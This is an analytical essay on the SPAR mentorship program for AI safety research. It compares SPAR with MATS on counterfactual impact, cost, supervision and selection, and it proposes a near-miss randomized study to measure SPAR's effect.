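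Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked its participants what they would most likely have been doing otherwise. About 24% said alignment research on their own, 13% said alignment research with a mentor, and 21% said a job at a tech company unrelated to alignment. Suppose one person who would have done alignment research alone and one who would have taken the tech job both joined a safety nonprofit afterward. MATS would count two placements, but the first person was already heading toward safety work and the second probably wasn't.

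A program can therefore have a high placement rate but a small effect. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring across the field, points out that fellowships that admit less committed people may lose more of them afterward but have more room to change what they do. Kairos claims most of the credit for many of its roughly 80 placements, based partly on surveys before and after its programs, but its funding announcement doesn't include the survey results.

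### What the format does well

SPAR costs very little per mentee. Kairos had three employees in January 2026. If all three had worked only on SPAR for six months, at $150,000 a year each, staff would have cost about $560 for each of the 400 mentees that spring. Computing would add to that, but MATS paid each summer 2026 fellow $15,000, not counting housing or office space.

The mentors' time is probably a larger burden. Assuming one mentor per project, the 137 projects in the spring 2026 round would have taken between 3,600 and 17,800 hours of mentors' time, or roughly two to nine years of full-time work. Although nobody pays for that time, mentoring can take mentors away from their own research. In MATS's winter 2023–24 program, 95% of mentors said that supervising one more person would have slowed their own projects.

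An hour of mentoring by a graduate student usually takes less away from the field than an hour by a senior researcher. Mentors in the same MATS program reported that their mentoring had improved by 18% on average, and SPAR promises its own mentors experience in managing research. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, research managers and senior people who can supervise others are particularly hard to find. SPAR might therefore do as much good by training its mentors as by training its mentees.

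For many mentees, the realistic alternative to SPAR is working alone. One facilitator of BlueDot's technical course often meets people who want to write their first paper by themselves, sometimes after a rejection from MATS. The facilitator advises them to join a program like SPAR instead. A mentor can choose a problem that is worth solving and solvable, which beginners generally can't do yet. Weekly meetings keep mistakes from wasting weeks of work, and teammates make it harder to give up quietly. The facilitator also thinks people learn research judgment, such as which uncertainty to resolve first, much faster from an experienced scientist. These benefits are plausible, but they depend on the mentor having good judgment and enough time.

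SPAR also lets mentors and mentees test whether research suits the mentee. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda similarly ran a remote training phase for 30 people before the winter 2023–24 MATS program. They attended online sessions for three weeks, then worked in pairs on a two-week research sprint. Nanda took ten of them into the main program, mostly based on their performance in the sprint. A SPAR mentor can watch people for longer, but Nanda could compare 30 people doing similar work. A first-time SPAR mentor may have only three or four mentees and little idea of what to expect from a beginner.

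Geographic reach is also an advantage, although it helps less once the round is over. One reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, and that the few open to applicants worldwide are for technical people. SPAR offers policy projects to people anywhere. But policy jobs often require living in Washington or Brussels, and some government posts require citizenship, so a mentee in Nairobi could do excellent policy research at SPAR and still have nowhere nearby to continue it.

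### Hours, supervision and pay

Even the most committed mentees barely have time for a junior author's share of a full-sized paper. The BlueDot facilitator estimates that a typical four-author NeurIPS paper takes each of the three junior authors 15 to 20 hours a week for about four months, or roughly 255 to 340 hours. SPAR's maximum is 260 hours in a round. A mentee who works the minimum of 65 hours would do about a quarter of a junior author's share at most. The estimate is rough, and teams can continue after Demo Day, but mentees near the minimum get more of an introduction to research than training in it.

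SPAR participants can get little supervision. SPAR's *For Mentors*, a call for one of the early rounds across several universities, asked advisers for one hour a week and let them leave students to manage the project among themselves. The minimum is now two hours a week for the whole team. At MATS in winter 2023–24, the median participant's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with that participant alone. A SPAR mentor with a team of four would have to give eight hours a week to match this, which is near the top of the range SPAR suggests.

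When a mentor has little time, someone else needs to notice problems. The organizers of the 2023 round admitted they were poorly placed to do this, whereas the organizers of a similar program in Oxford helped assign project tasks. SPAR has since required midterm and final reports, but a midterm report can arrive six weeks after a project went wrong. Kairos could at least use these reports to publish how many mentees finish, broken down by their weekly hours and their mentor's experience.

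Research managers, whom Kairos now plans to hire for SPAR, are a more direct remedy. MATS tried the idea in late 2023 with the participants supervised by Ethan Perez, one of its mentors. A staff member met each of them every week to ask how the project was going and what was holding it up, then sent Perez a written summary. Perez said these notes provided almost all the value of one-on-one check-ins. MATS extended the arrangement to most of its winter program and asked people what it was worth:

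| Winter 2023–24, median answer | Participants | Mentors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of research management | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Extra work accomplished | 10% | 10% |
| Productive hours gained | 10 | 4 |

At those values, a manager would be worth $7,000 to a team of one mentor and four mentees. If the manager cost $80,000 a round, 12 such teams would cover the cost. SPAR would probably need several times as many, because its participants work far fewer hours, so a 10% improvement would save them less time. But its less experienced mentors may need the help more than MATS's mentors did. The values are also people's own guesses about a service they got for free, so they are weak evidence of whether the research improved.

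The lack of pay keeps some people out. After its summer 2023 program, MATS asked alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. About 35% would have taken part for nothing, but the average minimum was $2,160 a month. MATS noted that the survey missed anyone who had stayed away because the stipend was too low. Fewer people would need money to work ten hours a week than to work forty, so SPAR should lose fewer people for this reason than an unpaid full-time program would.

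It is harder to say what SPAR loses by having no shared workplace. The median MATS participant that winter called the office a significant part of the program's value, made five professional connections, and found five potential collaborators. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that fewer people may stay in the field after short or remote programs, but gives no data. MATS let about a third of those it accepted for its extension that spring continue remotely. By then most had spent ten weeks working alongside their peers, so we may not learn much from their experience about mentees who never meet.

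### Is a lower average a problem?

In late 2025, Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, offered to bet against SPAR, at least on average. He had argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field should grow much faster. He expected growth to do more good overall even if it lowered the average quality of researchers, and thought selective programs later in the pipeline could keep standards high.

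Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. Habryka argued that people who get filtered out will push to get in anyway, which makes every way of judging talent less reliable. Kidd replied that MATS had raised its bar with every program for four years. Habryka thought the median participant had been getting worse and said half of the participants couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk.

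Kidd disputed this, pointing to better coding scores and mentor ratings and to an acceptance rate that had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. The falling rate didn't reassure Habryka, because it meant more people were trying to get past the filter. Kidd then brought up SPAR, which had just accepted about 300 people, three times as many as MATS. Kidd would bet that SPAR participants had significantly lower research impact on average than MATS participants, but acknowledged that there might be many other differences between the programs that could explain the gap. Kidd suggested following participants in several programs over time. Habryka readily accepted that MATS would come out ahead, but said this showed only that its selection was better than letting everyone in, which nobody had denied.

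Kidd would almost certainly win the bet. MATS chooses from stronger applicants, and nearly all its participants work at least twice as many hours as SPAR's, so they would do better even if SPAR taught more per hour. Following people for longer wouldn't show which program teaches better, because the two groups were different to begin with.

A lower average also doesn't mean a smaller total. The figures below are hypothetical, with research impact measured in invented points.

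| | Small program | Large program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 100 | 400 |
| Average impact per person | 10 | 4 |
| Total impact | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Average impact without the program | 5 | 3.5 |
| Impact the program added | 500 | 200 |

The large program's participants have a lower average but a higher total. They would have achieved most of that total anyway, so the small program adds more. If the large program's participants would have averaged 2 points without it, it would add 800 points, more than the small program. We would need the fourth row to know which case resembles SPAR and MATS, and the bet doesn't involve that row.

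Kairos and MATS both believe that a few people do most of the valuable work. If they are right, averages can also mislead, because one exceptional mentee could justify a whole round of SPAR. A program that admits 400 people is more likely to include such a person than a smaller program, but it also has to identify them.

Kidd and Habryka also disagreed about what good research talent is. Kidd accepted that many MATS mentors mainly want people who can carry out machine learning research, and was happy with that. Habryka cared more about whether people can judge what the field needs. Another MATS mentor said that most projects at a recent poster session looked shallow, and recalled a three-month internship in 2017 spent mainly sitting and thinking about AI safety. SPAR leaves even less room for that kind of thinking, since mentors choose the question in advance and mentees must present something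 at the end. It probably gives people more practice at running experiments than at deciding which ones are worth running.

### Does the field need more researchers?

Even if SPAR trains researchers well, AI safety may have a greater need for people with other skills. In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, a Berkeley research center, argued that the field now has a greater shortage of generalists than of researchers. They expected about 20 research fellowships to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people that year, compared with roughly 300 in seven programs for other kinds of work. SPAR is one of those fellowships, with more than 900 places across its two 2026 rounds. Organizations told Kairos and Constellation that a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings may attract five or fewer.

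The two organizations were launching a residency for generalists in the same post, so they had a reason to emphasize the shortage. But Kairos also runs the largest research program on the list, which makes it an unlikely source for this complaint. Both organizations say only that generalists are harder to find than researchers, not that they do more good. They also say that additional researchers now bring smaller returns, especially those outside the top 10% of research talent. That is a serious problem for SPAR, which takes hundreds of beginners at a time. Each new junior researcher also needs supervision from senior people, who are already scarce.

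Research programs can produce generalists too, although Kairos and Constellation say they rarely do. SPAR may have a better chance than most because it has so many first-time mentors. Someone can be an excellent research manager without being an excellent researcher, and supervising a small SPAR team is a low-commitment way to find out whether they are good at managing research. Kairos could encourage this by recording which mentors and mentees turn out to be good at running projects.

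The other objection, which a commenter raised about Kairos's grant, is that training more people could help AI companies move faster. Defenders of training programs usually reply that safety research is far more neglected than capabilities research. If there are, say, 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program adds 500 to each group, safety research grows by 50% and capabilities research by only 5%. This is a good answer if the two kinds of work are separate, but it is weaker if safety research makes products easier to sell, because then some of the 500 new safety researchers are also speeding up the companies.

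The evidence from MATS about where alumni go is fairly reassuring. In its 2024 survey, one of the 72 alumni who replied (1.4%) worked on capabilities. MATS has since reported a less favorable ratio, with alumni holding eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. Individual cases can still turn out badly. Someone who helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020 recalled that the participant they had most obviously influenced left another job a few months later to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

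Kairos's count of placements can't settle this for SPAR, because it would leave out any mentee who joined a capabilities team.

### Comparing mentees with near misses

The best way to isolate SPAR's effect would be to compare mentees who were narrowly accepted with applicants who were narrowly rejected. SPAR is well placed to do this because its popular projects turn away many people who could have done the work, so the choice between the last person accepted and the first rejected must often be close to arbitrary.

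Each mentor would rank the leading applicants before making offers. If two seemed equally good, the mentor would toss a coin, which would be fairer than a forced choice and would remove most of the selection effect. Researchers would follow both groups for two years, recording their jobs, publications and graduate study. They would also give everyone a short research task before and after the round, marked by people who didn't know who had been in SPAR. They would use the task results to test the claim about training and the job records to test the claim about careers. To see whether SPAR finds able people, they could compare mentors' ratings at the end of the round with what the mentees did later.

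Over two years, some rejected applicants would join AI Safety Camp or a later round of SPAR. If the rejected applicants did as well as the mentees, that would mean SPAR adds little to what people can find elsewhere, though mentored research might still be very useful. Others would get into another SPAR project in the same round. Leaving them out would make SPAR look better than it is, because the comparison group would then contain only people whom every mentor had turned down. The researchers should keep them in the group where the first close decision put them, even though this would make SPAR's effect look smaller.

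Applicants SPAR rejected also have less reason to answer its surveys. Kairos could search public records for both accepted and rejected applicants, as it did for its alumni, and have staff check the results without knowing who was admitted.

The biggest difficulty is sample size. If 10% of mentees and 5% of near misses found jobs in the field, a study would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One borderline mentee from each of 137 projects would provide less than a third of that, so the researchers would have to combine more than three rounds while Kairos was changing the program. The research task would give an answer much sooner, because scores carry more information than whether someone found a job. With 137 people in each group, a single round would be enough to detect an improvement of about a third of a standard deviation.
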